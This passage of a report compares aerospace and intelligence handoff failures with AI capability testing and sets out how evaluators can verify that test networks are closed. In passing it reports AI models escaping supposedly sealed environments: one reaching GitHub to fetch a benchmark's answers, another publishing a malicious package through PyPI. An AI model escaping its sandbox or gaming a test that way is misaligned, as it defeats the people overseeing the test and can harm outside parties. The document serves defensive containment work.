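Aircraft and spacecraft are lost too rarely to judge a reform by counting failures before and after it, as hospitals do with errors, so investigators study each loss at length. Their findings are useful here because aerospace work, like AI testing, often passes between separate companies that see little of what the others do. In each of the following cases, a wrong belief persisted through a handoff although several people could have corrected it.

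### Mars Climate Orbiter: a file in the wrong units

NASA launched the Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998 to observe the planet's weather. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California managed the project and navigated the spacecraft, which Lockheed Martin Astronautics built and operated from Denver. On 23 September 1999 the spacecraft fired its engine to enter orbit, passed behind Mars and never reappeared. The *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the loss to a data file that Lockheed Martin passed to JPL's navigators.

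The spacecraft controlled its orientation with spinning wheels. Sunlight pushing on its lopsided solar array made the wheels gradually speed up, so the spacecraft fired small thrusters to slow them down. Each firing also nudged it off course. Software on the ground worked out the size of each nudge and wrote it to the file, which the navigators used to calculate the spacecraft's path.

An *interface specification* is a document that sets the form and units of whatever one party passes to another. The specification for this file required impulse (force multiplied by time) in newton-seconds, but the file gave it in pound-force seconds. One pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software underestimated every impulse by a factor of 4.45.

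Suppose, as an invented example, that one firing delivered an impulse of 1 pound-force second, which is 4.45 newton-seconds. The file contained the number 1, and the navigation software read it as 1 newton-second. The spacecraft weighed 629 kg at launch, so its speed changed by about 7.1 millimetres per second, but the software recorded a change of 1.6. If nothing corrected the 5.5 millimetres per second difference, and ignoring gravity, the predicted position would be wrong by about 47 km after 100 days. The real spacecraft also fired its thrusters 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators had expected. Engineers had dropped a planned daily flip that would have cancelled the build-up of angular momentum, and nobody told the navigators.

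The estimates of how close the spacecraft would come to Mars fell as it approached:

| Source of the figure | Closest approach to Mars |
|---|---|
| Plan for the last course correction | 226 km |
| Estimates in the week after that correction | 150–170 km |
| Estimate about an hour before arrival | As low as 110 km |
| Lowest altitude the spacecraft could survive | 80 km |
| Recalculation after the loss, with the right units | 57 km |

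The software's developers could have compared the file with the specification, but they lacked training in using the specification. An *end-to-end test*, which runs a whole chain from first input to final result, could also have exposed the mismatch, but the board found no sign that anyone had completed one for this software. The spacecraft also calculated its own speed changes, correctly and in metric units, and transmitted them to Earth, but the navigators didn't learn they had this second source until long after launch.

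The navigators suspected that something was wrong. Formatting errors made the files unusable for the first four months, so they relied on emails from the contractor announcing each thruster firing and estimated the effects themselves. Within a week of starting to use the repaired files in April 1999, they saw that these understated the thrusters' effect. But their tracking measured speed only along the line to Earth, and the thrusters pushed mostly at right angles to that line, so they couldn't tell how large the error was. Through the spring and summer, their different methods of calculating the spacecraft's path kept giving different results.

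These doubts stayed in emails and conversations. The project had a formal procedure for such problems, the "Incident, Surprise, Anomaly" report, but some of the team didn't understand its purpose. The navigators were also in a weak position to press their concerns. They had joined shortly before launch, missed the design reviews, and assumed that the spacecraft closely resembled an earlier one, Mars Global Surveyor. The operations project was running three missions at once, and only a team leader and one navigator handled this one. In that position, they probably thought an unexplained discrepancy was more likely to be a flaw in their own model than a mistake in someone else's file.

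Shortly before arrival, the team discussed an extra manoeuvre to raise the spacecraft's path but didn't attempt it. Nobody had prepared it, tested it or agreed on when to use it.

On 27 September, four days after the loss, the navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies. The units error was found two days later. They could have had the same conversation at any time since April with almost no effort, but no procedure that people actually followed required it.

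The board named the failure to use metric units as the root cause, following a NASA definition of a root cause as the first controllable mistake in a chain. SpaceRef's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss* reproduces a NASA statement that "The problem here was not the error", but the failure of NASA's engineering checks to detect it. The second view is more useful for designing a handoff, because people will keep making small mistakes with units and settings whatever they are told.

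### ValuJet 592: cargo marked "empty"

On 11 May 1996, a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades about ten minutes after leaving Miami, killing all 110 people on board. *In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain* (1997), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, traces the fire to chemical oxygen generators in the cargo. These canisters make oxygen through a reaction that also gives off intense heat. SabreTech, which did heavy maintenance for ValuJet, had given them to the airline to carry.

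Unused generators needed safety caps to stop them from going off by accident, and packaging and labels that showed what they were. In any case, ValuJet had a policy of not carrying hazardous materials. SabreTech delivered unused generators without caps. According to AVweb's *Close-Up*, a stock clerk who did not understand the danger had labelled them "empty".

SabreTech's shipping staff and the ValuJet employees who accepted the load could have checked the canisters against the rules. But SabreTech's shipping department had no formal system for tracking hazardous materials, and ValuJet had not made sure that staff at either company knew its policy or had the right training. The label made a check even less likely, because someone who reads "empty" has little reason to look inside. When Anthropic falsely told its models that they had no internet access, the effect was similar.

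The NTSB divided the cause among three parties. It also distinguished probable causes from contributing ones:

| Party | Probable cause | Contributing cause |
|---|---|---|
| SabreTech (contractor) | Failed to prepare, package and identify the unused generators properly | None listed separately |
| ValuJet (airline) | Failed to oversee its contract maintenance properly | Failed to make sure that both companies' staff knew the no-carry policy and had training in hazardous materials |
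| Federal Aviation Administration (regulator) | Failed to require smoke detectors and fire suppression in this type of cargo compartment | Failed to monitor ValuJet's maintenance and SabreTech's certificate adequately, or to respond adequately to earlier generator fires |

ValuJet's poor oversight ranks as a probable cause, alongside SabreTech's handling of the generators. The airline could hire another company to do the work, but it still had a duty to make sure the work was done properly. Aerossurance's *ValuJet Flight 592* quotes the NTSB's cautious conclusion that SabreTech "might not have mishandled" the generators if ValuJet had ensured that SabreTech's employees had the right training.

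Lopez reported that Jim Hall, the NTSB's chairman, called the crash a "failure up and down the line". Spreading blame that widely could easily have left no one taking responsibility, as happened among Darley and Latané's bystanders. The NTSB avoided this by naming a different duty for each of the three parties, so none could claim that its job was another's.

The regulator's share of the responsibility concerned fire protection, a safeguard that did not depend on anyone packing the cargo correctly. The compartment had no fire suppression because it was designed to smother a fire by limiting its air supply. That design is reasonable for ordinary baggage, but oxygen generators supply their own oxygen. Smoke detectors and fire suppression might have given the crew a better chance even after the contractor and the airline had failed.

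### Starliner: a test that stopped too soon

Boeing's Starliner is a capsule designed to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. It first flew on 20 December 2019, without a crew, on an Atlas V rocket from another company, United Launch Alliance (ULA). The capsule set its clock by reading the time from the rocket. It had to wait for the terminal count, the last part of the countdown, because the rocket sets the correct time only then. A coding error made it read the time nearly 11 hours before launch, according to NASA's *Boeing’s Starliner Makes Progress Ahead of Flight Test with Astronauts*.

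The capsule separated from the rocket as planned and was supposed to fire its engines to reach a stable orbit. Its software calculated that this point in the flight had passed hours earlier, so it skipped the burn. Radio trouble delayed the commands that controllers in Houston sent by hand, and by the time they arrived, the capsule had used too much fuel to reach the station. It landed safely two days after launch.

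Boeing and ULA had simulated the launch together, but they ended the simulations when the capsule separated from the rocket, before the burn due about half an hour after liftoff. In Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems*, Boeing's programme manager, John Mulholland, acknowledged that running the joint test "a number of minutes longer" would have revealed the fault. Boeing tested later phases of the flight separately, presumably starting each one with a correct clock. If so, both tests could pass because neither would have run the burn with the wrong time.

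Mulholland denied that the team had taken shortcuts. A single simulation from launch to docking takes more than 25 hours, and the team had not realised how much depended on the clock. The length of the simulation is a weaker explanation than it sounds, because Boeing could have caught this fault by having the first segment overlap with the second.

After the clock failed, engineers searched the rest of the software and found another serious mistake. The capsule discards its service module before re-entry. The module's propulsion controller came from a different programme, and it needed one map of the thrusters while the module was attached and another after it separated. SpaceNews reported that the second map was missing from the interface control documents, which describe how parts must work together. Tests didn't reveal this because the real controller was in New Mexico for another test,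 and the simulated one used in its place also lacked the correct map. Engineers sent up a correction about three hours before landing. Without it, the service module could have struck the capsule and damaged its heat shield.

Catching the two faults would have required different checks. In the clock fault, the capsule didn't do what its designers intended, so a longer test would have exposed the problem. The thruster map fault came from an incomplete document, so even a careful comparison of the controller with that document would have found no discrepancy.

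Neither fault is a pure example of a handoff failure. NASA attributed the clock problem to Boeing's code and found many points at which Boeing's own quality checks should or could have caught the two faults. A single company that built both the rocket and the capsule might have made the same mistake. But the joint tests stopped at about the point where ULA's part of the flight ended, which is a natural place to stop when two companies split the work.

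A joint NASA and Boeing team first listed 61 corrective actions and ended up with 80 recommendations. NASA also promised to place staff with Boeing's software team and to review the interface documents to identify the source of the definitive data for each connection.

### NASA's share of the blame

NASA had chosen to limit its involvement in Starliner. Under a contract awarded in 2014, Boeing developed and owned the capsule, and NASA would pay for flights. In June 2024, Starliner carried its first two astronauts. Several thrusters failed as it approached the International Space Station, briefly leaving the crew without full control. The astronauts docked safely, but NASA brought the capsule home without them.

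In February 2026 NASA released its investigation of that flight and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, the agency's most serious category. NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, said, "While Boeing built Starliner, NASA accepted it." He also criticised a "limited-touch" approach that had left NASA without the knowledge it needed to certify the capsule confidently, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026).

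The investigators concluded that this approach had led to "gaps in end-to-end verification, validation, and interface management", in a passage Zimmerman quotes in *NASA on Starliner*. The rules had barred NASA's teams from giving feedback during key stages of the design, or from insisting that Boeing resolve the feedback they did give. Some checks were therefore missing by agreement, and NASA's engineers could not have fully made up for that by being more diligent.

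In another case, NASA had a limited contractual right to see Boeing's flight simulator data but never used it, according to *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, a June 2026 report by the agency's inspector general. The inspector general thought NASA had been overconfident at first because Boeing had long experience and was using parts that had already flown. JPL's navigators had similarly assumed that their spacecraft would resemble an earlier one.

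Zimmerman, who writes about the space industry, thinks closer supervision is the wrong lesson. SpaceX had the same freedom as Boeing and built a capsule that works, so Zimmerman thinks NASA should stop buying from companies that perform badly. The comparison is fair. SpaceX won certification in 2020 and has completed 12 crewed missions, so a hands-off contract can't fully explain Starliner's troubles.

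But to avoid bad suppliers, a buyer has to recognise them before an accident, and in 2014 Boeing's record made it look like a safe choice. NASA could also have read Boeing's simulator data without returning to the close control over design that Zimmerman objects to.

The investigators traced many of the gaps they found in 2026 to how NASA set up the programme years earlier, so their findings don't show that the 2020 reforms failed. But such gaps can last for years. In June 2026, NASA and Boeing were still working on Starliner's propulsion problems and had no firm date for its next flight, which will be uncrewed, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026).

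### What labs and evaluators can take from these cases

Writing a requirement down does not ensure that people follow it. The Orbiter's specification was correct, and ValuJet had a policy that would have kept the generators off the aircraft, but in each case the people who needed to apply the rule didn't know it well enough. A contract that promises a closed network likewise records only what should be true, so somebody still has to test whether the network is closed. As the missing thruster map shows, somebody also has to check whether the document covers everything that matters.

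End-to-end tests can find faults that tests of separate parts miss, but only if they are designed well. The Orbiter's repaired files loaded normally and the navigation software accepted them, so a test that only confirmed the transfer would have passed. To find the fault, testers would have needed a thruster firing whose effect they already knew. Starliner's tests needed to use the real controller and run a few minutes longer. Duration matters for AI tests too. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, which a one-hour rehearsal would not have revealed.

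The buyer's duty to verify applies most directly to the labs that were Irregular's customers. The NTSB reasoned that SabreTech's mishandling of the generators did not excuse ValuJet from overseeing the work. By the same reasoning, a misconfiguration by Irregular would not excuse a lab. To meet this duty, a lab needs a contractual right to see the evaluator's evidence, and it has to use that right.

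The comparison is weaker when a government body such as AISI runs a test on its own systems, because the lab isn't buying anything and may have no right to inspect those systems. Like SabreTech, the lab is then handing over a potentially dangerous item with some of the usual protection removed, and it should at least label the item accurately. For an AI model, that would mean telling the evaluator which safeguards are off and what the lab knows about how the model behaves without them.

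### How far the comparison goes

Investigators know the outcome, so they can easily pick out the warning that mattered. Mulholland said of Starliner that once Boeing had found the error, "it's very easy to see what we should have done". The Orbiter's navigators probably dealt with other discrepancies that turned out to be harmless. The board urged the team behind NASA's next Mars landing to raise every concern and pursue it until someone resolved it. That advice is sensible for a team a few weeks from landing, but following it takes time, and the board didn't estimate how many false alarms it would produce.

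These cases were also chosen because they failed after somebody left an assumption unchecked. Many successful missions may have had equally careless handoffs that happened to do no harm. The board noted that JPL had navigated spacecraft between planets successfully for 30 years. Without knowing how often unchecked handoffs turn out well, nobody can tell from these cases how much an end-to-end test or closer oversight reduces the risk. The I-PASS studies, despite their flaws, are better evidence on that kind of question, while aerospace investigations are more useful for showing how a particular mistake got past each person who could have stopped it.

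An AI agent is also harder to contain than a spacecraft because it can search for weaknesses. The Orbiter's wrong units pushed its calculated path off in a consistent way, and its engineers could have rehearsed each stage of the flight because they knew what the spacecraft was supposed to do. A model in a hacking test has the task of finding openings, and it may take a route that nobody thought to rehearse. A successful rehearsal is therefore weaker evidence of safety for an AI test than for a space flight.

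Evaluators have an advantage over the Orbiter's navigators because they can easily repeat a network check before every batch of runs and can switch the machines off if they notice a problem during a run.

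## What do failures between agencies show about divided command?

A lab has much less control over a government body such as AISI than over a company it hires. Agencies of the same government are often in a similar position, since neither is the other's customer and each answers to its own superiors. In 1994 the US Air Force shot down two US Army helicopters. Before September 2001 the CIA and the FBI failed to find two men who went on to hijack an airliner. In both cases, people on one side had information that people on the other side needed.

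### The Black Hawk shootdown

To protect Kurdish refugees after the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies barred Iraqi aircraft from northern Iraq. US Air Force fighters patrolled this no-fly zone, while US Army Black Hawk helicopters carried people and supplies to Kurdish villages inside it. Controllers aboard an AWACS, a radar aircraft, were responsible for directing both. On 14 April 1994, in clear weather, the pilots of two F-15 fighters mistook two Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. TWZ's *Tragic friendly fire incidents are nothing new in modern air warfare* ranks this as the deadliest friendly-fire incident involving US military aircraft since the end of the Cold War.

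The fighters and the helicopters had separate chains of command that met only near the top. *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident* (Leveson, Allen and Storey, 2002) describes how much the two services' procedures differed by the time of the shootdown.

| Matter | Army helicopters | Air Force fighters |
|---|---|---|
| Entering the zone | Had an official exception that let them in before the fighters' daily sweep | Expected to find no friendly aircraft there |
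| Radio frequency | Stayed on the one for aircraft travelling to the zone | Switched to the one for use inside it |
| Radio equipment | Lacked anti-jamming radios | Had instructions to turn anti-jamming off for several types of aircraft, but not for Black Hawks |
| Identification code | Sent the code for outside the zone, unaware that there was another | Looked for the code for inside the zone |
| Flight times | Changed from day to day | Received no helicopter flight plans |

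Some of these differences were deliberate. The helicopters got their exception because they often flew to a town just inside the zone. The operation's commander testified that staff had told him the frequency was chosen for safety, because the helicopters had older radios. These arrangements might have been safe if the fighter pilots had known about them, but nobody told the pilots about the exception or adjusted their radio instructions.

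The AWACS crew could have made up for all this. It usually learned the helicopters' movements by radio and passed them on to other aircraft. One controller handled aircraft on their way to the zone and was supposed to hand them over to a second controller when they entered it. But crews had stopped doing this for helicopters, probably because helicopters usually stayed near the border and handing them over twice seemed a waste of effort. On 14 April the Black Hawks flew deep into the zone. The first controller didn't recognise or look up the code name they gave for their destination, and he thought they were still near the border.

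Mountains then blocked the helicopters' signals, and their symbol disappeared from the radar screens. A surveillance officer sent an electronic arrow to the senior director's screen to ask about it. The director didn't respond, and the arrow vanished after 60 seconds.

The crew's testimony is messier than the common summary of the case, which is that each member thought another was tracking the helicopters. Leveson and colleagues recount that the surveillance staff said the controllers were responsible for all aircraft inside the zone, while the controllers said surveillance was responsible for unknown aircraft everywhere. When investigators asked who was responsible for tracking the Black Hawks, the crew's commander said he didn't know, and the senior director answered, "No one is responsible", according to the article *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*. These people faced possible prosecution,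 so their answers may have been partly a defence. Still, the answers don't suggest that the crew had clearly divided the work and one person then lapsed.

The crew was also poorly prepared. It was their first day working together, and they had done only one of the two required simulator sessions. Their commander had flown only one mission in the previous three months and was not currently qualified, according to the accident board president, whose opinion GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, later reprinted. The Air Force had put experienced staff on board to guide new crews through local practice, but one was taking a break in the galley and another was napping.

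### Eight minutes

The lead fighter pilot detected a slow, low-flying aircraft and reported it to the AWACS. A controller answered that he had nothing on radar there. The pilot sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no consistent reply. When he reported the contact again, the controller could see something at that position but didn't say it might be friendly.

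Investigators first blamed the missing reply partly on the helicopters' wrong code. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) disputes this, citing an Air Force analysis that found some of the queries the pilots described should have produced a reply whatever the code. Nobody has established why they didn't. The AWACS was receiving the helicopters' identification signals during the same period, at one point continuously for two minutes.

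The two pilots each flew past the helicopters once. The leader looked for three or four seconds and his wingman for two or three, at speeds and distances that made the markings hard to see. The Black Hawks carried extra fuel tanks on small wings, and the tanks resembled the weapons on the Hind, a helicopter flown by Iraq. The leader reported Hinds and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman said "Tally two". The leader took this as confirmation, but the wingman later testified that he meant only that he had seen two helicopters. A proper read-back ("two Hinds, confirmed") would have forced him to identify the helicopters or admit that he couldn't.

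The pilots fired about eight minutes after the first radar contact.

### The officer who could have stopped the attack

The AWACS carried a command officer who represented the air commanders and had authority to call off an attack. The standing orders required pilots to tell this officer about any unidentified aircraft they intercepted. Officials told GAO that the orders were meant to slow such encounters so that commanders could check the facts. There was plenty of time to check. The ground-based mission director thought the fighters could have flown back to Turkey, refuelled and returned before the helicopters could leave the zone.

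The pilots didn't contact the command officer, and he didn't intervene. He testified that he had heard them discuss a visual check but thought they hadn't yet committed to an attack, and had no idea they would act so quickly. He seems to have been waiting for a request that the pilots didn't think they needed to make.

His authority should also have been clearer to others. A former commander of the air component told the accident board that the command officer "had no decision-making authority", and the board repeated this as fact. GAO found that the standing orders and several better-informed witnesses contradicted the former commander. Only a week before the accident, another command officer had ordered F-15 pilots to abandon an intercept. The pilots ignored him at first and later complained that he was too cautious. The director of air operations then told the fighter squadrons' representative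 that the command officer's word was final.

This makes it harder to excuse the pilots' silence as confusion. Officials blamed poor discipline among the F-15 pilots and a rivalry with F-16 pilots, two of whom were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes later. But GAO thought nobody could say whether the outcome would have been different if the pilots had made the call. An officer who believed no friendly aircraft were in the area might have approved the attack.

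### Practical drift

Scott Snook, an Army officer who studied organisations, explained the shootdown as a case of *practical drift* in his book *Friendly Fire* (2000). Planners write rules for the worst case, in which every unit depends closely on the others. In practice, units rarely meet and the full rules seem to waste time, so each unit keeps only the parts that suit its own work. Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift* describes this as local units breaking away from a centralised design. Nothing bad happens, so the new habits become normal. When the units do come to depend on each other, each acts on its own habits while expecting the others to follow the original plan.

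This last step makes drift more dangerous than ordinary rule-breaking. If everyone knew that the AWACS no longer handed over helicopters, the fighter pilots could ask about helicopters directly. The danger arises because the pilots rely on a rule that somebody else has stopped following.

The helicopter schedules are a good example. The leader of an F-16 squadron had made a special effort to get them because his pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet helicopters. The leader of the F-15 squadron, whose pilots never flew such missions, made no similar effort. Leveson and colleagues report that the commander of the whole operation, who flew F-16s himself, saw helicopter schedules at his own briefings and assumed that every squadron received them. He also flew as a passenger on the Black Hawks and came away thinking that the AWACS tracked them well. He formed a false picture of the operation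 even though he made more effort to observe it firsthand than many senior people would.

Drift doesn't explain everything that went wrong. Bisbey (2014), in *Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams*, defines it as an unintentional departure from written procedure, but somebody had officially approved the helicopters' early entry. Leveson and colleagues also found that the operation had never established procedures for handing over helicopters inside the zone, so the AWACS crews had no correct practice to drift from and adapted the rules for other aircraft as best they could. They rightly doubt Snook's view that a broken computer terminal, which had separated the two controllers, helped to explain the missing handover, because controllers usually skipped it even when they sat side by side.

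An Air Force task force took a narrower view, blaming two individual failures, the AWACS crew's inaccurate picture and the pilots' misidentification, and seeing no sign of a larger Air Force problem. Both failures were real, but better performance would not have given the pilots the flight schedules or the AWACS crew a written rule for helicopters. The military's remedies suggest that it also saw a wider problem. Within days it put helicopter flight times in the daily orders, gave the Black Hawks radios that could reach the fighters, and defined the AWACS crew's duties more closely. According to GAO, a review 18 months later produced 166 more recommendations.

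### Two names that nobody put on a watchlist

*The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004) describes a slower failure. In January 2000 the CIA followed Khalid al-Mihdhar, a Saudi it linked to al-Qaeda, to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur. It had a copy of his passport and knew that he held a US visa. The CIA lost track of him and his companions in Bangkok. On 15 January he and one of those companions, Nawaf al-Hazmi, flew to Los Angeles. In March the CIA's officers in Bangkok reported that Hazmi had taken the flight.

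The CIA did not tell the FBI, which was responsible for finding terrorists inside the United States, about Hazmi's journey. It also did not ask the State Department to add either man to the watchlist used to refuse visas and stop suspects at the border. According to one CIA message, the agency had passed Mihdhar's travel documents to the FBI. The commission found no evidence that this had happened, but anyone who read the message would have had good reason to believe it.

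In June 2001, analysts from the CIA and FBI met FBI agents who were investigating an al-Qaeda attack on an American warship, and showed them photographs from Kuala Lumpur. The CIA analyst knew about Mihdhar's visa but didn't mention it. He later said he wasn't authorised to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information. The FBI analyst also held back some intelligence because of restrictions on sharing it with criminal investigators.

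In late August an FBI analyst working at the CIA put the records together, and both men, Mihdhar and Hazmi, went on the watchlist. By then they were in the United States. The FBI's New York office had 30 days to search for Mihdhar because the request was marked routine. An FBI agent who worked on criminal cases offered to help, but an FBI analyst told him that the rules didn't allow it. On 11 September Mihdhar and Hazmi helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

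### Secrecy rules and missing owners

Secrecy explains only some of the missed chances, though people often remember it as the cause. The commission did recommend that agencies share far more, but in early 2000 the CIA could have nominated both men for the watchlist without giving the FBI anything, and no secrecy rule prevented it. The CIA officers who knew about the visa and the flight didn't treat the watchlist as their job.

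In summer 2001, by contrast, people withheld information because they thought the rules required it. The rules were only partly to blame. The commission concluded that the criminal agent could lawfully have joined the search and that everyone involved had misunderstood the restrictions. A confusing secrecy rule can therefore block more sharing than intended, because people who aren't sure whether they may share something can avoid trouble by saying nothing.

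The two causes need different remedies. More sharing wouldn't have helped much in 2000 if everyone who read the file had still assumed that someone else would act. The commission compared the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests and prescribe drugs with no attending physician to make them work as a team. But putting someone in charge wouldn't have been enough in 2001 if that person had also believed that the law forbade a proper search.

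It is unclear how much either remedy would have helped. The commission thought a more urgent search might have found the men, who were living under their own names. But it also thought investigators starting in late August would have needed luck as well as skill.

### Passing command from one person to the next

American emergency services have a standard way to make sure that somebody is in charge. Fire agencies in California developed the Incident Command System after the wildfires of 1970, when departments that had come to help each other struggled to work together. The system later spread to most kinds of American emergency response. Each incident has one commander at a time, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) teaches a set procedure for replacing that person:

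1. The outgoing commander briefs the incoming one, face to face if possible, and they assess the situation together.
2. A written record goes with the briefing. The standard form covers the situation, the objectives, the actions so far, the people and equipment assigned, and who reports to whom.
3. They set the exact time at which command passes.
4. They tell everyone working on the incident who is now in charge, and from when.

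The first commander stays responsible until the agreed time, even if someone more senior has arrived, so the two can't each assume that the other is in charge. The AWACS controllers had no such rule for the helicopters.

The system also has an arrangement called *unified command* for agencies that can't give each other orders. Each agency with legal responsibility for the incident appoints a commander, and these commanders agree on one set of objectives and one plan. A single operations chief then directs the crews in the field, while the agencies keep their separate powers.

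Evidence that the system works is thinner than its wide use suggests. Bigley and Roberts (2001) closely studied one large, experienced Californian fire department and found that the system let crews reorganise quickly without losing control. Buck, Trainor and Aguirre (2006) examined its use in nine disasters and concluded that it works best when the people using it already belong to a common community and face demands that are routine for them. Neither study isolated the transfer of command, or compared similar emergencies with and without it. The case for the four steps rests mostly on the same reasoning as the case for I-PASS, which has much better data behind it.

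The finding about community raises a concern for AI testing, where a lab and a government evaluator may work together only a few times a year. Borrowing a form from firefighters won't give them firefighters' shared habits, so they would probably need to rehearse.

### GAO's practices for agencies that must work together

GAO also published a guide in 2023 that lists eight practices meant to help agencies work together successfully: define common outcomes, ensure accountability, bridge organisational cultures, identify and sustain leadership, clarify roles and responsibilities, include the relevant participants, pool resources and information, and develop and update written guidance and agreements.

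Most of this is hard to disagree with, which limits its use. The most valuable part is the word "update", as the operation in Iraq shows. When the operation changed its mission in September 1991, it abolished the post responsible for communication between the Army helicopters' headquarters and the air staff. Leveson and colleagues note that nobody created another channel or revised the operations plan, which still described a sensible arrangement that no longer existed. In the months before the shootdown, the helicopter unit had also stopped sending anyone to the weekly scheduling meeting.

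GAO drew its practices from published research, expert interviews and its own reviews of government programmes. This basis makes them a reasonable checklist, but it doesn't show how much any one practice reduces failures. An agency can also claim to have "clarified roles" without deciding who checks a particular setting.

### A lab and a government evaluator

The slow divergence in Iraq is more like AISI's outdated decision to allow internet access than like the open connection in Irregular's tests. To catch this kind of change, a lab and an evaluator have to compare the agreed setup with the actual one periodically, and again whenever either side changes something. This includes approved changes, since the helicopters' exception was official and the pilots still didn't know about it.

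A good record is weak evidence that no comparison is needed. The operation in Iraq had flown more than 50,000 hours over three years without a major accident. The commander's mistake about the schedules is also easy to repeat. Anthropic's staff mostly see closed networks in their own hacking tests, so they could assume that an outside evaluator's tests are closed too, though it is unknown whether anyone there reasoned this way.

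Confidentiality in AI testing deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. AISI has good reasons for its secrecy rules, but an engineer who sees something alarming may not know whom they are allowed to tell. The case of the FBI analyst suggests that the engineer may then follow a stricter rule than the one that applies. Confidentiality rules should therefore state what people may always pass on, including warnings to other labs that use the same evaluator.

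Someone also has to be in charge at every moment of a test. Runs like those in Anthropic's incidents last too long for one person to supervise, so responsibility has to pass between people even when the test stays within one organisation. The four steps suit these handoffs and would take a few minutes per shift. The person in charge should usually work for the organisation hosting the environment, because the host can see the network and shut down the machines.

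The party in charge of a test shouldn't be the only one who can stop it. The lab should keep its own authority to do so, and both sides need to understand that anyone with that authority may use it without being asked. The command officer on the AWACS had the power to call off the attack, but he was still expecting the pilots to ask for guidance when they fired.

The Army helicopter and Air Force fighter units shared a commander, who within days of the shootdown ordered both to change their procedures. A lab and a government evaluator have no common superior, so they have to agree on who is in charge before a test begins.

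## How can a test environment be checked before the first run?

A single attempt to reach the internet from the right machine would have shown Irregular and its customers that their supposedly closed network was connected to it. This is ordinary network engineering. The harder tasks are designing a check that will fail if something is wrong, getting the right people to run it, and making sure the model gets the same environment they checked.

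### Turning "no internet access" into a test

A test environment described as having "no internet access" may have been planned or configured that way and still be able to reach the internet. In September 2026 GitHub released a tool that checks the files in which companies set rules for its AI assistant, Copilot, because faulty settings "can prevent policies from being enforced". *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?* (2026), by the consultancy Convective, cites this as a case of a rule failing silently. Someone reading the file would see the intended rule even if the software was not applying it.

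To establish the fact, somebody has to try to get out. A reasonable procedure has six steps:

1. The evaluator lists every outside connection the test needs, with a reason for each. Often there is only one, to the model's API. Anthropic allows only that one by default, and asks its partners to keep the API keys outside the environment.
2. A checker sets up a server on the public internet that records everything that reaches it. The checker owns the server, so a successful attempt affects nobody else.
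3. The checker tries to contact the server from every machine in the environment, including the simulated targets, using every type of traffic the machines can send. Lookups of website names need a separate attempt because networks often handle them differently.
4. The checker compares both ends. If the network blocks only incoming replies, an attempt can look like a failure from inside even though the message reached the server.
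5. The checker repeats the attempt from a machine that is deliberately online. If this attempt also fails, the server or the script is broken and the earlier failures mean nothing.
6. If anything arrives that shouldn't, nobody starts a run until someone has found the route, closed it and repeated the whole check.

The result is a claim that another person can test. For example, the claim might be that at 9 a.m. on Monday all 14 machines failed to reach a named server with any of six types of traffic, while a control machine succeeded.

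A direct attempt to connect to the outside is a much better check than a long history of uneventful runs, because it would reveal an opening the first time. Suppose a model goes outside an open environment in one run in 10,000. An evaluator could then do 1,000 runs with the network open and still have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

The list of permitted connections needs its own review, because the connection attempts can fail to reveal a mistake in it. In Frontier Security's test, Kimi K3 reached GitHub, which was on the list. A checker's private server would not have been on the list, so the network would probably have blocked it and the environment would have passed the check. Someone reading the list and asking what a model could do at each site might have noticed that GitHub held the benchmark's answers.

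The check can also cover whether the model can send data out through a permitted connection. A test might allow access to PyPI so that the model can install Python software, but in one of Anthropic's incidents Mythos 5 used PyPI to publish a malicious package. A local, read-only copy of the software would let the model install what it needs without being able to publish anything.

The simulated targets need particular care because the model's task is to take control of them. If a target's own software blocks internet access, a model that takes over the machine may be able to remove the block. The block should therefore run on equipment the model can't control, and the checker should repeat the attempts to reach the internet with full control of each target.

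### Who should check, and when

The people who built the environment should run the check, since they can fix what they find. But they will tend to try the routes out that they thought of while building it, which are the ones they are most likely to have closed, so someone else at the evaluator should repeat the check. Irregular has said it is setting up an internal team to challenge its own assumptions about containment. This should help, though the team will work under the same deadlines and management as the engineers.

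A lab could also run part of the check itself, without access to the evaluator's network. With the evaluator's agreement, it could briefly replace the model behind the API with a simple script that sends only connection attempts aimed at the lab's own server. If any arrived, the lab would know that the network was open, even if the evaluator's documents described it as closed.

The script would be especially useful when the evaluator is a government body that keeps its methods secret, because writing it doesn't require any information about the test. The lab would learn little from it about machines that the model can reach only by breaking into them, so the evaluator would still have to check those.

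Anthropic requires verification before every evaluation. The environment should also be checked again after any change to the machines, the network rules, the list of permitted sites or the harness. Given AISI's experience with Mythos 5, it should also be reviewed before a more capable model is tested, even if the network hasn't changed.

People can't check thousands of runs by hand at the pace Irregular works, so a script can make the attempts at the start of each run, and the harness can withhold the task from the model until all of them have failed. Checking every run matters more when the evaluator builds fresh machines for each one, as NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends where possible. Fresh machines prevent one agent from finding what another left behind, but each new set could differ from the one that passed the check.

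### Making sure the checked environment is the one in use

A check is of little use if somebody changes the settings before the run. The evaluator can keep the whole configuration in files: the machines, network rules, permitted sites, prompt, time limits, computing budget and active safeguards, along with the model version that the lab reports. Software can then calculate a *fingerprint*, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character of the files. The evaluator stores the fingerprint with the results of the check, and the harness does not start if the files it has loaded produce a different one.

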